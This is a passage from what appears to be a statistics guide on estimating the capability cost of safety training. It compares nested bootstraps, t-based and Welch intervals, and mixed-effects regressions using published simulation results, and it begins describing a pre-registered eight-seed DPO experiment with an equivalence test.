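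Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduced the five-step method as the Multi-Bootstrap. They also released 25 copies of BERT that differ only in the random choices of pretraining. The first step depends on the baseline:

- **A separately trained control.** The bootstrap draws runs independently for each recipe, as above.
- **Several pretrained models, each tested before and after safety training.** The bootstrap draws pairs, so a pretrained model's general strength or weakness cancels.
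- **One fixed checkpoint.** The bootstrap resamples only the safety-trained runs and the items.

Sellam and colleagues applied the paired version to a method for reducing gender bias. They gave each of the 25 models extra training on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, and measured how closely each model's handling of 60 occupations followed the actual gender balance in those jobs. The extra training lowered this bias measure from 0.42 to 0.26, and the measure rose in only 0.1 percent of the resamples. Accuracy fell from 62.6 to 62.3 percent, in effect a small capability cost, but it rose in about a fifth of the resamples.

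They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text and compared them with the models that had only had the extra training. The new models' bias measure was lower by another 0.064. This difference reversed in 0.5 percent of resamples when the bootstrap resampled only the seeds, 5.3 percent when it resampled only the occupations, and 13.2 percent when it resampled both. A team that resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence for a difference that could easily be due to chance.

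Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap becomes accurate as the numbers of runs and items both grow large. This is fairly reassuring with 25 runs, but the proof does not show how large the error is with three runs.

### Nested and crossed data

Data are *crossed* when every run includes every item, as in the example with six models. They are *nested* when each unit belongs to only one larger unit. For example, each attempt may belong to one task, and each task to one application. People use "nested bootstrap" for both cases, although the resampling differs.

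Tests of agents often produce nested data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which models operate 15 mobile apps by tapping and typing. Each app has its own tasks, such as sending money to a contact. Each task comes in many configurations with different stored data, colour themes and starting screens, and the model makes several attempts at each configuration. Within each app, the bootstrap resamples tasks, then configurations of those tasks, then attempts at those configurations. It does not resample the apps, so the interval supports claims about these 15 apps only.

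The team simulated 200 experiments, each with 8 tasks per app, 27 configurations per task and 3 attempts per configuration. They based the success rates and noise levels on real results. When they resampled only the attempts, the intervals contained the true overall score in 17 percent of experiments. Resampling configurations too raised this coverage to 56 percent, and also resampling tasks raised it to 95 percent. With 200 experiments, the 95 percent figure is accurate to within about 3 points.

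The first interval does so badly because it measures only the uncertainty from the 9,720 attempts, which contributes a standard error of about 0.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 120 tasks. Success rates in the simulation differed between tasks in the same app with an SD of 25 points, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points when averaged over the tasks.

Resampling at every level can also make an interval too wide. If the bootstrap draws whole tasks, it already captures some answer noise, because each task's average contains the noise of its attempts. Resampling the attempts as well adds that noise again.

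Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, measured the effect in simulations of a text classifier, with several texts by each person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling only the people gave 91.7 percent coverage, and resampling both people and texts gave 94.7 percent. With about three texts per person, resampling both made the intervals too wide, because the noise within each person is then a large part of the total, and counting it twice makes the variance about 1.4 times too large.

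### Too little seed variance

With crossed data, the bootstrap has two problems that bias its variance estimate in opposite directions. First, resampling *n* runs reproduces, on average, only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance from the training seed.

Suppose two safety-trained runs score 70 and 74. A quarter of the resamples contain the first run twice, a quarter contain the second twice, and half contain one of each. The resampled averages are therefore 70, 74 and 72, with a variance of 2. The usual unbiased estimate of the variance of the average is 4, so the bootstrap estimate is half as large. With only one run, every resample contains that run, so the estimated seed variance is zero and the nested bootstrap is equivalent to an item bootstrap.

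The interval in this example is the range of the two scores, 70 to 74. If item and answer noise are negligible, it contains the true average only when the two runs fall on opposite sides of that average, which happens 50 percent of the time. The next table gives approximate coverage for other numbers of runs, assuming a fixed baseline and normally distributed scores.

| Safety-trained runs | Coverage of the 95 percent interval |
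|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 20 | 93% |

Multiplying the seed variance by *n*/(*n* − 1) would make it correct on average. The intervals would still be too narrow, because bootstrap percentiles don't include the equivalent of the *t* multipliers needed when there are few runs.

When two recipes are run twice each, the interval extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one recipe and a run of the other. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that if the recipes are equal, this interval includes zero two-thirds of the time. The four scores can fall in six equally likely orders, and in two of them both runs of one recipe beat both runs of the other, so a team using this interval would wrongly report a difference one time in three.

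### Counting the residual three times

The second problem makes intervals too wide. The *residual* is what remains of each run's score change on each item after removing the run's overall score change and the item's average score change. It consists of the safety-trained model's answer noise and the interaction between runs and items.

Owen finds that, with many runs and items, a bootstrap that resamples both counts the residual's variance about three times. Resampling runs counts it once, because each run's average still contains a little of the residual. Resampling items counts it again, because each item's average does too. Resampling the two together adds it a third time, because the combinations of run and item also vary from one resample to the next.

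Owen's exact result also includes the shrinkage of the seed variance. For a fixed baseline and a long test that every run answers in full, it simplifies to

average bootstrap variance = (1 − 1/*r*) × *T*²/*r* + *J*²/*n* + (3 − 2/*r*) × *E*²/(*rn*)

where *r* is the number of safety-training runs, *n* is the number of items and *T* is the seed SD. *J* is the SD between items, which includes the baseline's answer noise because every run is compared with the same baseline answers. *E* is the SD of the residual. The true variance is *T*²/*r* + *J*²/*n* + *E*²/(*rn*), so the bootstrap counts the residual twice with two runs, 2.3 times with three and 2.6 times with five.

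Owen cites McCullagh's 2000 proof that no bootstrap gives the exact variance for crossed data, even when the table is complete and the noise is uniform. One could correct the estimate by subtracting twice the variance that the naive bootstrap gives when it resamples single answers, but the result may be negative. Owen considers a slightly wide interval acceptable if the residual is not the main source of variance.

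The overcounting grows with each additional crossed source. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that with three crossed sources, the bootstrap variance can be about seven times too large if only the residual varies. A team that resamples runs, items and prompt formats together could therefore get a needlessly wide interval.

Overcounting probably also explains part of the result from D'Oro and colleagues, who attribute the rise in coverage from 17 to 56 percent to real uncertainty about which configurations a model will meet. But in their simulation the SD between configurations of the same task was only 5 points, which would add less than 0.1 points to the standard error if the differences were independent. The configurations combine three crossed features, and the bootstrap counts answer noise several times because it resamples each feature separately. The interval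 widened mostly because of this overcounting, and it was still far too narrow until the bootstrap also resampled the tasks.

### How the two errors combine

The two errors can partly cancel. The next table shows the results of applying Owen's formula to the invented 1,000-item test, with one prompt format and a fixed baseline. Each run gives one answer per item, and the baseline gives as many answers as all the runs together. The method-by-item interaction has an SD of 25 points, and each model's answer noise has an SD of 30 points. Each cell gives the true standard error, then the one the bootstrap implies on average, in points.

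| Runs | Seed SD 0.3 | Seed SD 1.5 | Seed SD 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 / 1.56 | 2.16 / 1.56 | 4.67 / 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.25 / 1.41 | 1.63 / 1.59 | 3.35 / 2.61 |
| 3 | 1.12 / 1.28 | 1.41 / 1.46 | 2.77 / 2.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 / 1.13 | 1.20 / 1.28 | 2.20 / 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 1.01 / 1.08 | 1.66 / 1.65 |

The competition-mathematics model has the smallest seed SD, and for it the bootstrap slightly overestimates the standard error with two or more runs. The Greek reasoning model has the largest, and for it the bootstrap gives a third of the true standard error with one run and is still noticeably too small with three. The close match at a seed SD of 1.5 is a coincidence of these noise levels, and a team with two or three runs could not check whether it applies. Even at that seed SD, coverage would fall below 95 percent, because the bootstrap is right only on average and any one pair of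 runs may be unusually close together.

Knopov and Shvai measured the coverage in simulations for their work on equivalence testing. The simulated score measures how well a model separates two groups of 2,000 items each. Each experiment compared two equally good recipes, with 2 to 12 runs per recipe, all scored on the same items. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each combination of settings. The correlation in the table is between two runs' scores on the same items.

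| Seed SD (points) | Runs per recipe | Correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2–12 | 0.8 | 98–100% |
| 0.5 | 2–12 | 0.8 | 96–99% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 5–8 | 0.8 | 94–95% |

When runs are more correlated, their residual is smaller, so overcounting it makes up for less of the missing seed variance, and coverage falls. Safety-training runs that start from the same checkpoint are probably similar, as they were in the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues. Averaging many answers per item makes the estimate more precise, but it also shrinks the residual, which can make a two-run bootstrap less reliable.

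An item bootstrap did much worse. At a seed SD of 1 point, its coverage was about 53 percent regardless of how many runs the simulated team averaged, because averaging more runs narrowed the interval as quickly as it reduced the estimate's error.

For three or fewer runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend *Welch's interval*, which treats each run's score as a single observation, allows the two recipes to vary by different amounts, and uses a *t* multiplier. They compared it with the nested bootstrap on real data from two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The difference between the two ways of training was 0.6 points. The nested bootstrap gave a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 1.6, while Welch's method gave a 90 percent interval from −3.2 to 4.3. Welch's interval is more than three times as wide despite its lower confidence level, and it reflects the uncertainty from four runs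 much better.

When all the runs answer the same items, Welch's interval does not account for uncertainty from the choice of items, so it supports a claim about the recipes on this test but not on all similar questions.

The simulations in the table used one kind of score and one test size, and the two recipes always had equal seed SDs. The results are good evidence for the direction of the errors, but the exact percentages would differ on other tests.

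### Short tests

The bootstrap can also fail when there are too few items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, using 20,000 sets of results for each size from models with known accuracy. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, a formula justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 items, this interval contained a single model's true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. Coverage was worse on shorter tests, and the item bootstrap's coverage was also below 95 percent. Paired comparisons of two models had the same problem.

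An extreme case shows the cause most clearly. If a baseline and its safety-trained version get the same result on all 50 items of a test, every difference is zero, so every resampled average is zero and the interval has no width. But even if the models' results truly differed on 5.8 percent of such questions, a 50-item test would show no differences one time in twenty.

Attempts at a single agent task are an even smaller sample. D'Oro and colleagues found that, with three attempts per configuration, the usual interval for a success rate contained the true rate 25 percent of the time, because most configurations succeeded every time or failed every time, which gives the interval zero width. The *Wilson interval*, which pulls the estimate toward one half and never has zero width, contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time.

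Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single model and a Bayesian method for comparisons. The Bayesian method first assumes that every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then updates on the test results. In their simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that it had the right coverage at every test size, for both single models and pairs, partly because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they changed that distribution, the method generally still did at least as well as the usual formula. In the paired simulations, though, they drew the two models' accuracies independently, so large gaps were common. A model and its safety-trained version usually have similar accuracy, so the simulations provide less direct evidence for that case.

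Anglin proposes a simpler fix that keeps the bootstrap but adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. In Anglin's simulations, this brought coverage for a single proportion to 95 percent or slightly above, even for small samples and accuracies near 100 percent. A similar fix for a paired comparison would add one item that only the baseline gets right and one that only the safety-trained model gets right, though Anglin did not test this.

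These errors are small compared with those from leaving out the training seed. At 100 items, the usual formula loses 2.5 percentage points of coverage, while Knopov and Shvai's item bootstrap lost more than 40. A team with several hundred items usually has more reason to worry about its number of runs.

### When to use a nested bootstrap

For crossed data, a nested bootstrap is reasonable with at least five runs of each recipe and a few hundred items. Five runs can still be too few when the seed causes most of the variance, as shown by the 90 percent coverage in Knopov and Shvai's simulations. If most of the variance is residual, the interval will be wider than necessary, so a real capability cost is harder to detect, but false detections are rare. For nested data, the bootstrap should resample every level that the claim generalizes over, and the top resampled level needs enough units. D'Oro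 and colleagues had only 8 tasks per app, but their overall score combined 120 tasks.

Resampling cannot reveal a kind of run that the team has never observed. Knopov and Shvai examined a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers trained with identical settings. A minority of the classifiers did much worse than the rest. A random sample of ten runs would contain none of the worst 5 percent about 60 percent of the time. Bootstrap resamples of those ten runs would then contain none either, so the recipe would appear never to fail.

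With two or three runs, a team can use a *t*-based interval and limit its claim to the questions on the test. If it needs a claim about all similar questions, it can add two variances: the variance between the runs' average score changes, divided by the number of runs, and the variance between the questions' average score changes, divided by the number of questions. The sum counts the residual variance twice, so the estimate is slightly cautious.

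In the invented example with three runs and a seed SD of 1.5, the sum gives a standard error of about 1.51 points. Only part of that variance comes from the three runs, so the appropriate *t* multiplier is about 2.25 rather than 4.30. The interval is ±3.4 points, compared with about ±2.9 for the nested bootstrap. A mixed-effects model does a similar calculation by estimating each variance separately.

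## Mixed-effects models fitted to evaluation data

Like the nested bootstrap, a mixed-effects model accounts for several sources of variation at once, but it uses regression instead of resampling. The regression predicts each answer from the conditions that produced it, and estimates both the average effect of safety training and how much that effect varies between items, prompt formats and training runs.

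### The regression

When answers are right or wrong, the usual choice is a *logistic* regression, which models the log-odds of a right answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 75 percent has 1.1 and 98 percent has 3.9. Log-odds can take any value, so adding several effects never gives a chance below 0 or above 100 percent.

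For one baseline checkpoint and several safety-trained runs, the regression is

log-odds of a right answer = *α* + *u*(item) + *v*(format) + *S* × [*β* + *s*(item) + *w*(format) + *t*(run)]

where *S* is 1 for a safety-trained model and 0 for the baseline.

| Term | Meaning | Role in the variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | The baseline's log-odds on a typical item in a typical format | Cancels |
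| *u*(item), *v*(format) | How much easier or harder this item or format is for both models | Cancels |
| *β* | The average effect of safety training | The score change itself |
| *s*(item) | How far the effect on this item departs from the average | *I* |
| *w*(format) | How far the effect in this format departs from the average | *F* |
| *t*(run) | How far this training run departs from the average run | *T* |

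*α* and *β* are *fixed effects*, single numbers that the regression estimates directly. The other terms are *random effects*. For example, the regression treats the 1,000 values of *s*(item) as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its standard deviation. Statisticians call *s* and *w* *random slopes* because they let the difference between the two models vary. The regression has no separate term for answer noise because a 75 percent chance of a correct answer already implies that some answers will be wrong.

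If the baseline is a separately trained control, the regression also needs a term for each control run. If the runs answer each item several times, it needs a term for each combination of run and item as well.

Messing treats items, prompt variants and repeated answers as random effects, and temperature, language model and scoring method as fixed effects. Prompt variants count as random only if they are interchangeable, with the same task, content and answer format. Two phrasings of the same instruction can therefore share a random effect, but requiring a single letter and allowing an explanation are two conditions to report separately.

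The mixed-effects model also has to cross formats with items. The variance analysis by Romanou and colleagues instead nests prompt changes within items, so it treats a typo in one question as unrelated to a typo in another. That works for measuring how fragile individual answers are, but the analysis has no term for a format that lowers the safety-trained model's performance on every item, and a longer test cannot average out that effect.

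### What happens without the slopes

Without *s*(item), the regression assumes that safety training shifts every item's log-odds equally. It then treats ten answers to one item as separate evidence about the average effect, although all ten share whatever is unusual about that item.

If each model answers every item on the invented 1,000-item test ten times, and seeds and formats are ignored, the true standard error is 0.90 points. A linear regression on the scores without item slopes would give 0.46, and its 95 percent interval would contain the true score change only about 69 percent of the time. With one answer per item, both calculations give 1.56. Omitting the item slopes does no harm then, because they cannot be distinguished from answer noise.

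Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated psychology experiments to measure the effect of omitting the random slope. Each simulation tested whether an effect differed between two groups of units, much as a team might test whether safety training reduces performance more on chemistry items than on algebra items. There were 24 units and no true difference between the groups. Without the random slope, the difference was statistically significant in 17 percent of simulations with four repeats per condition, 27 percent with eight and 40 percent with sixteen. With the slope, the rate was about 6 percent.

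Complicated regressions often fail to converge, which tempts people to drop terms. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, warns that including every possible slope can also make real effects harder to detect. But in Barr's more complex design, including only the slope that matched the tested effect kept false positives near 5 percent, and a regression with every slope except that one did worse than a regression with none. For a capability cost, the terms to keep are therefore *s*, *w* and *t*. Leaving out *t*(run) does the most harm, because each run supplies a thousand or more answers.

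### Converting log-odds to percentage points

If *β* is −0.25, an item with a baseline of 50 percent falls by 6.2 percentage points, one at 90 percent by 2.5 and one at 98 percent by 0.6. The loss in points therefore differs between items with different baselines, even if the item slopes have no variance in log-odds.

The capability cost is the average chance of a right answer across items without safety training, minus the average with it. Calculating the loss for only the typical item gives a different answer. Suppose the typical item has log-odds of 1.1 without safety training, and item difficulty has an SD of 2.4. If safety training lowers the typical item's chance from 75 to 70 percent, the loss is 5.0 points. The average over all items falls from 64.4 to 61.3 percent, a loss of 3.2 points, because many items are so easy or so hard that a small shift in log-odds barely changes the chance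 of a right answer.

To get an interval, the team draws many plausible sets of values for the regression's terms, converts each set to a capability cost in the same way, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. If the claim is about all similar questions, each draw should also include new questions.

### NIST's comparison of 22 models

NIST AI 800-3, the publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, is also the most prominent argument for using these regressions on AI tests. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 commercial-grade models through their developers' APIs on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). They compared *generalized linear mixed models*, the family that includes the logistic regression above, with plain averages.

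For generalized accuracy, the regression and the plain average gave similar estimates. Both gave valid intervals, but the regression's were often narrower. Using several answers per question also narrowed the plain average's interval, but by less than the regression did.

The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. A standard regression of this kind assumes that effects add on the log-odds scale and that item difficulties follow a normal distribution. NIST reports good results in both real and simulated data, provided the regression is "well specified", and notes that there are some ways to check the regression's assumptions.

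A mixed-effects model probably helps less in estimating a capability cost than in estimating a single model's generalized accuracy. Much of the uncertainty in that accuracy comes from how hard the sampled questions are, and a paired comparison already removes most of this uncertainty without a regression.

The regression also provides information about the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had the same average score, about 83 percent, but their scores varied for different reasons. The models' repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on Formal Fallacies, a set of logic problems, while scores differed more between questions on a task about small tables. A team could therefore collect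 more answers per question for the first task and use more questions for the second.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method and software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute, fits the regressions by Bayesian methods. The analyst states a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each term, and then updates it with the data. The result is a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the prior and the regression are right. The method also uses *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a small group of items toward the average of similar groups.

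The first example uses a regression to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The credible intervals are 44 to 49 percent for coding and 83 to 85 percent for reasoning. Miller's formula gives practically the same 95 percent intervals, 44 to 50 and 83 to 85, because partial pooling changes almost nothing with this many questions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are overconfident because the ones in their plot are much shorter than the credible intervals, but those bars show one standard error, and a 95 percent interval is about four times as long.

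The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Both models answered the same questions, but the regression has no item term, and Luettgau and colleagues compare it with t-tests that are also unpaired. A team that used this regression to measure a capability cost would lose the benefit of pairing.

The third example is closer to what a safety team needs. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks a model succeeded every time or failed every time. A regression that assumes ordinary coin-flip variation fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues used a *beta-binomial* version, which fitted much better. It gives each combination of model, task and reasoning setting its own success rate, scattered around the predicted one. Like the item slope, this scatter allows a model to be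 unexpectedly good or bad at a particular task.

Luettgau and colleagues give little evidence for their claim that the method is robust with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their GAIA example has ten attempts per *task*, but 11,650 attempts in total. They also did not simulate small tests with a known true value, so their examples cannot show how often the intervals contain it. Partial pooling can stabilize an estimate from 15 answers, but it does so by relying on other tasks or on the prior.

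Their rule treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which makes it unreliable for safety claims. Suppose the baseline scores 75 percent on 1,000 items and the safety-trained model scores 70 percent on 100 items. The intervals are roughly 72 to 78 and 61 to 79, so the models count as equivalent despite a measured loss of 5 points, and only because the second test was short. The same regression can give an interval for the difference between the models, which a team can compare with a margin fixed in advance.

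*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applies HiBayES to a larger set of agent tests. An interaction term between model and temperature showed that raising the temperature clearly lowered one model's success rate but had no effect on the other's, a difference that comparing the two at a single temperature would have missed.

The NIST and HiBayES studies both tested released models without retraining any of them, so their intervals apply to those checkpoints and not to the recipes used to train them. Neither study included a term for training run, like *t*(run) in the regression above.

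### Training settings as random effects

One study did fit such regressions to retrained models. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, compared two ways of fine-tuning the language model BART to summarize news articles. The newer method, R3F, adds a penalty meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. They trained the baseline with 18 seeds, and R3F with every combination of three penalty strengths, two types of noise and five seeds. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100.

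The best R3F model had a ROUGE-1 score of 44.72, compared with 44.15 for the best baseline. Averaged over all 30 runs, R3F scored 41.06, which was 3.1 points below the baseline. The penalty strength was mostly responsible for the drop. It accounted for 15 percent of the variance in ROUGE-1, while the seed accounted for 0.7 percent.

Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, but they measure it as a share of the variance in the scores of individual summaries. The seed's effect has an SD of about 1.1 points, roughly twice the 0.57-point advantage of the best R3F model. A long test averages out the differences between summaries, which have an SD of 9.6 points, but not the seed's effect.

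The decomposition may also understate run-to-run variation, because it has one term per seed number, shared by the six runs that used that number. Two runs with the same seed but different settings can still diverge by chance, and a separate term for each of the 30 runs would capture this. An earlier proposal, *DECoVaC* (2019), comes closer to this by arranging settings, seeds and reruns in a hierarchy.

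A bigger problem is that the significance test, as written in the paper, includes a random effect only for the summaries. It gives a *p*-value below 0.0001 for R3F's loss of 3.1 points. But the effect of penalty strength has an SD of 5.0 points, which alone gives an average over three strengths a standard error of 2.9 points. The loss is therefore not significant if the three strengths stand for a wider range of settings that a developer might use. If the claim concerns only those three strengths, penalty strength should be a fixed effect, and the evidence for a loss is much stronger.

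Developers of safety training face the same choice with settings such as the share of safety examples in the data. A developer who always tunes these settings first would learn more from comparing tuned models, with the tuning repeated for each run.

The regression can also show on which inputs a method helps or hurts. Hagmann and colleagues added article readability as a fixed effect and let the difference between the methods depend on it. The best R3F model's advantage on ROUGE-2, a related score, was larger for articles that were easier to read. A safety team could do the same with a label for sensitive topics, to see whether safety training reduces capability mainly on questions that resemble dangerous ones.

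### Few levels and unstable estimates

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) provides the best evidence on how these regressions behave when data are sparse. Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed 29,923 attempts at agent tasks by 54 models with 13 harnesses, across nine benchmarks that each used only two or three of the harnesses. They used five methods to split the variance, including a logistic regression fitted by *maximum likelihood* (the standard method without priors) and a Bayesian version of the same regression.

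The next table shows the share of variance that each method assigned to the interaction between model and item, the counterpart of *s*(item).

| Benchmark | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian | Distance-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (competitive programming) | 0% | 11.6% | 44.0% |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0% | 5.7% | 57.4% |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0% | 3.3% | 48.4% |
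| GAIA | 4.1% | 10.2% | 48.1% |

Maximum likelihood estimated the interaction variance as zero on five of the nine benchmarks. The models on those benchmarks are very unlikely to have had exactly the same strengths and weaknesses. Most combinations of model, item and harness had only one attempt, so the data could hardly separate the interaction from noise. A zero estimate has the same effect as leaving out the slope. The distance-based figures are an upper bound, because that method does not separate noise from the interaction.

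Studies usually have as few training runs as harnesses. In the invented 1,000-item test, with three runs, one answer per item and a true seed SD of 1.5 points, a maximum-likelihood fit would estimate the seed variance as exactly zero about 35 percent of the time. If seeds cause nearly all the uncertainty, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors would contain the true score change about 75 percent of the time with three runs and 85 percent with five, almost the same rates as with the nested bootstrap. Small-sample corrections for linear mixed models serve the same purpose as the *t* multipliers.

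A Bayesian fit avoids the zero estimate, but with two or three runs the prior largely determines the estimate. Hardy and colleagues used a software default prior that allows standard deviations of several units, which is loose but workable in log-odds. When they used the same prior in a linear regression on scores between 0 and 1, the harness's share of the variance on GAIA rose from 4 to 47 percent. The prior was far too wide for that scale, on which no two harnesses can differ by more than 1.

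For the seed SD, the same default prior would put half its weight above 1.9 log-odds, enough to move a score of 75 percent to 31 or 95 percent. HiBayES uses a much tighter prior for several of its grouping terms. Under that prior, a seed SD as large as the Greek reasoning model's would be very unlikely. The retraining experiments suggest a prior between these two. For an item at 75 percent, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.15 log-odds puts half its weight below about 1.9 percentage points and 95 percent below 5.5. With so few runs, a team should report the interval under at least two priors.

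### Scores near 100 percent and all-or-nothing items

Near 100 percent, small changes in the score correspond to large changes in log-odds. If the baseline gets 198 of 200 items right and the safety-trained model gets 194, the score falls by 2 percentage points and the log-odds fall by 1.1. The same fall in log-odds would lower a score of 50 percent to 25 percent, but results on 200 easy items don't show that safety training would do this on a harder test. When a model gets every item right, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, and a Bayesian estimate depends on the prior.

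A linear regression avoids the stretching, but it has other problems when scores are near the floor or ceiling. On SciCode, a test of research programming where every model scored below 10 percent, Hardy and colleagues found that items accounted for 24 percent of the variance in the linear regression and 77 percent in the logistic one. Part of the difference comes from the change of scale, so readers cannot compare shares of variance across the two regressions.

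The assumption that item difficulty follows a bell curve matters most when converting log-odds to points. For example, a baseline model could average 50 percent on two tests, each with an SD of 4 log-odds between items. Difficulty might follow a bell curve on the first test, while on the second, as in GAIA, the model almost always solves half of the items and almost never solves the rest. If safety training lowers the log-odds of solving every item by 0.25, the score falls by 2.3 points on the first test and by less than half a point on the second. A regression that assumed a bell curve for the second test could overstate the loss about fivefold. Multiple-choice tests break the assumptions in another way, because guessing keeps accuracy near 25 percent on even the hardest four-option items.

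A simple check catches many of these problems. If every model answered the same items, the capability cost that the regression predicts for those items should be close to the plain difference between the average scores. If it is not, the team should trust the plain difference and look for the error in the regression.

### Incomplete data

A mixed-effects regression is most useful when some combinations of run, item and format are missing. A team might run out of money before testing every run in every format, or test some items more often than others. A plain average then favours whichever run got the easy items. The regression adjusts for this by estimating each item's difficulty from the results of the other models that answered it.

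The tested combinations have to overlap. Hardy and colleagues had results for only 209 of the 702 possible pairs of model and harness, but nine models appeared on all nine benchmarks and linked the rest. If a team tested the baseline only in one format and the safety-trained model only in another, no analysis could separate the effect of training from the effect of format. A Bayesian regression would still produce an estimate, but as Hardy and colleagues point out, a prior cannot replace the missing comparison.

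The reason answers are missing also matters. Suppose the test software discards answers that time out, and the safety-trained model times out more often because it reasons longer about hard questions. The remaining answers would then overstate that model's capability, and neither a regression nor a bootstrap would reveal this bias.

### Choosing between the regression and the nested bootstrap

| | Nested bootstrap | Mixed-effects regression |
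|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Runs and items are fair samples | The same, plus the shape of the random effects and how they add up |
| Two or three runs | Too narrow when seeds matter | Just as narrow with maximum likelihood; depends on the prior if Bayesian |
| Few items, or scores near 100 percent | Can give an interval with no width | Can fail with maximum likelihood; depends on the prior if Bayesian |
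| Missing combinations | Needs reweighting or a complete subset | Handles them if the tested conditions overlap |
| What the team learns | An interval for the score change | Also the size of each source of variation, and which items lose most |
| Computing time | Usually minutes | About 6 minutes per benchmark and 5.5 hours for all nine together (Hardy and colleagues) |

The bootstrap is a better default than regression when at least five runs of each recipe have been evaluated on the same few hundred items. It gives a result directly in percentage points, and there are fewer ways to get it wrong. A regression fitted to the same data is still useful for planning the next experiment, because it estimates the standard deviations used in the variance formula.

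The regression is better for unbalanced designs, such as one where each run uses a different format and a different part of a large test. It also suits agent tests with repeated attempts at each task, provided it allows for tasks that a model always passes or always fails. If the scorer gives partial credit in steps, an ordinal version of the regression can use the grades directly, as the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* recommends.

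With two or three runs, a team has little reason to prefer either method to a *t*-based interval unless it has good evidence about seed variation in similar training to put into a prior. For two fixed checkpoints that each answered every item once, in one format, the paired standard error is enough.

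## A pre-registered experiment with eight training seeds

Choosing the checkpoint, the scoring rule or the tolerable loss after seeing the results can often make a drop in capability look small. Ye Yuan, an independent researcher, fixed these choices in writing before most of the training runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. The experiment used eight training seeds, while most of the capability studies described so far used one or three. Its main analysis was an *equivalence test*, which checks whether a change lies within a margin fixed in advance.

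### The training and the frozen plan

Yuan started from one checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B, already trained to imitate examples of work on company filings to the US financial regulator. Each run trained that checkpoint for 180 steps of DPO, with an added term to keep the model imitating the preferred responses. The starting checkpoint is the baseline, so the baseline contributes no seed variance.

The training data contained 647 pairs of responses. In 447 pairs, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of a filing, and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures, dates or references. In the other 200, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool. No pair taught the model to refuse requests, and Yuan did not test safety. The experiment therefore measures the capability cost of one kind of preference training, and its results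 are not estimates of the cost of safety training. A developer could reuse the design by replacing the financial pairs with safety pairs.

Three tasks of 160 items each measured capability:

- **Extraction.** The model reads a passage from a filing and returns the company's ticker (the code for its shares), the section and the date.
- **JSON.** The model writes a request to one of eight software tools in JSON, a structured text format.
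- **Routing.** The model sorts a question into one of five categories by replying with the exact label.

Yuan ran seeds 0 and 1 as a pilot, froze the plan on 18 June 2026 and then ran all eight seeds. Rerunning a seed on this set-up reproduced the same weights, so Yuan had already seen the results for seeds 0 and 1, and only the other six were new. Outsiders have to take the order of events partly on trust, because Yuan first published the repository in October and its earlier dates have no independent timestamp.

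The plan named step 180 as the checkpoint to test. About halfway through training, the run with seed 4 scored 76.9 percent on JSON, 22 points below the baseline. By the end it scored 93.8 percent, 5 points below. If the plan had not named a checkpoint, a researcher could have reported either loss.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test checks for evidence against the assumption that the true change is at least as large as the margin, here 5 points, whereas an ordinary significance test checks for evidence against the assumption that nothing changed. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests (TOST), each with a 5 percent risk of error. One is used to rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

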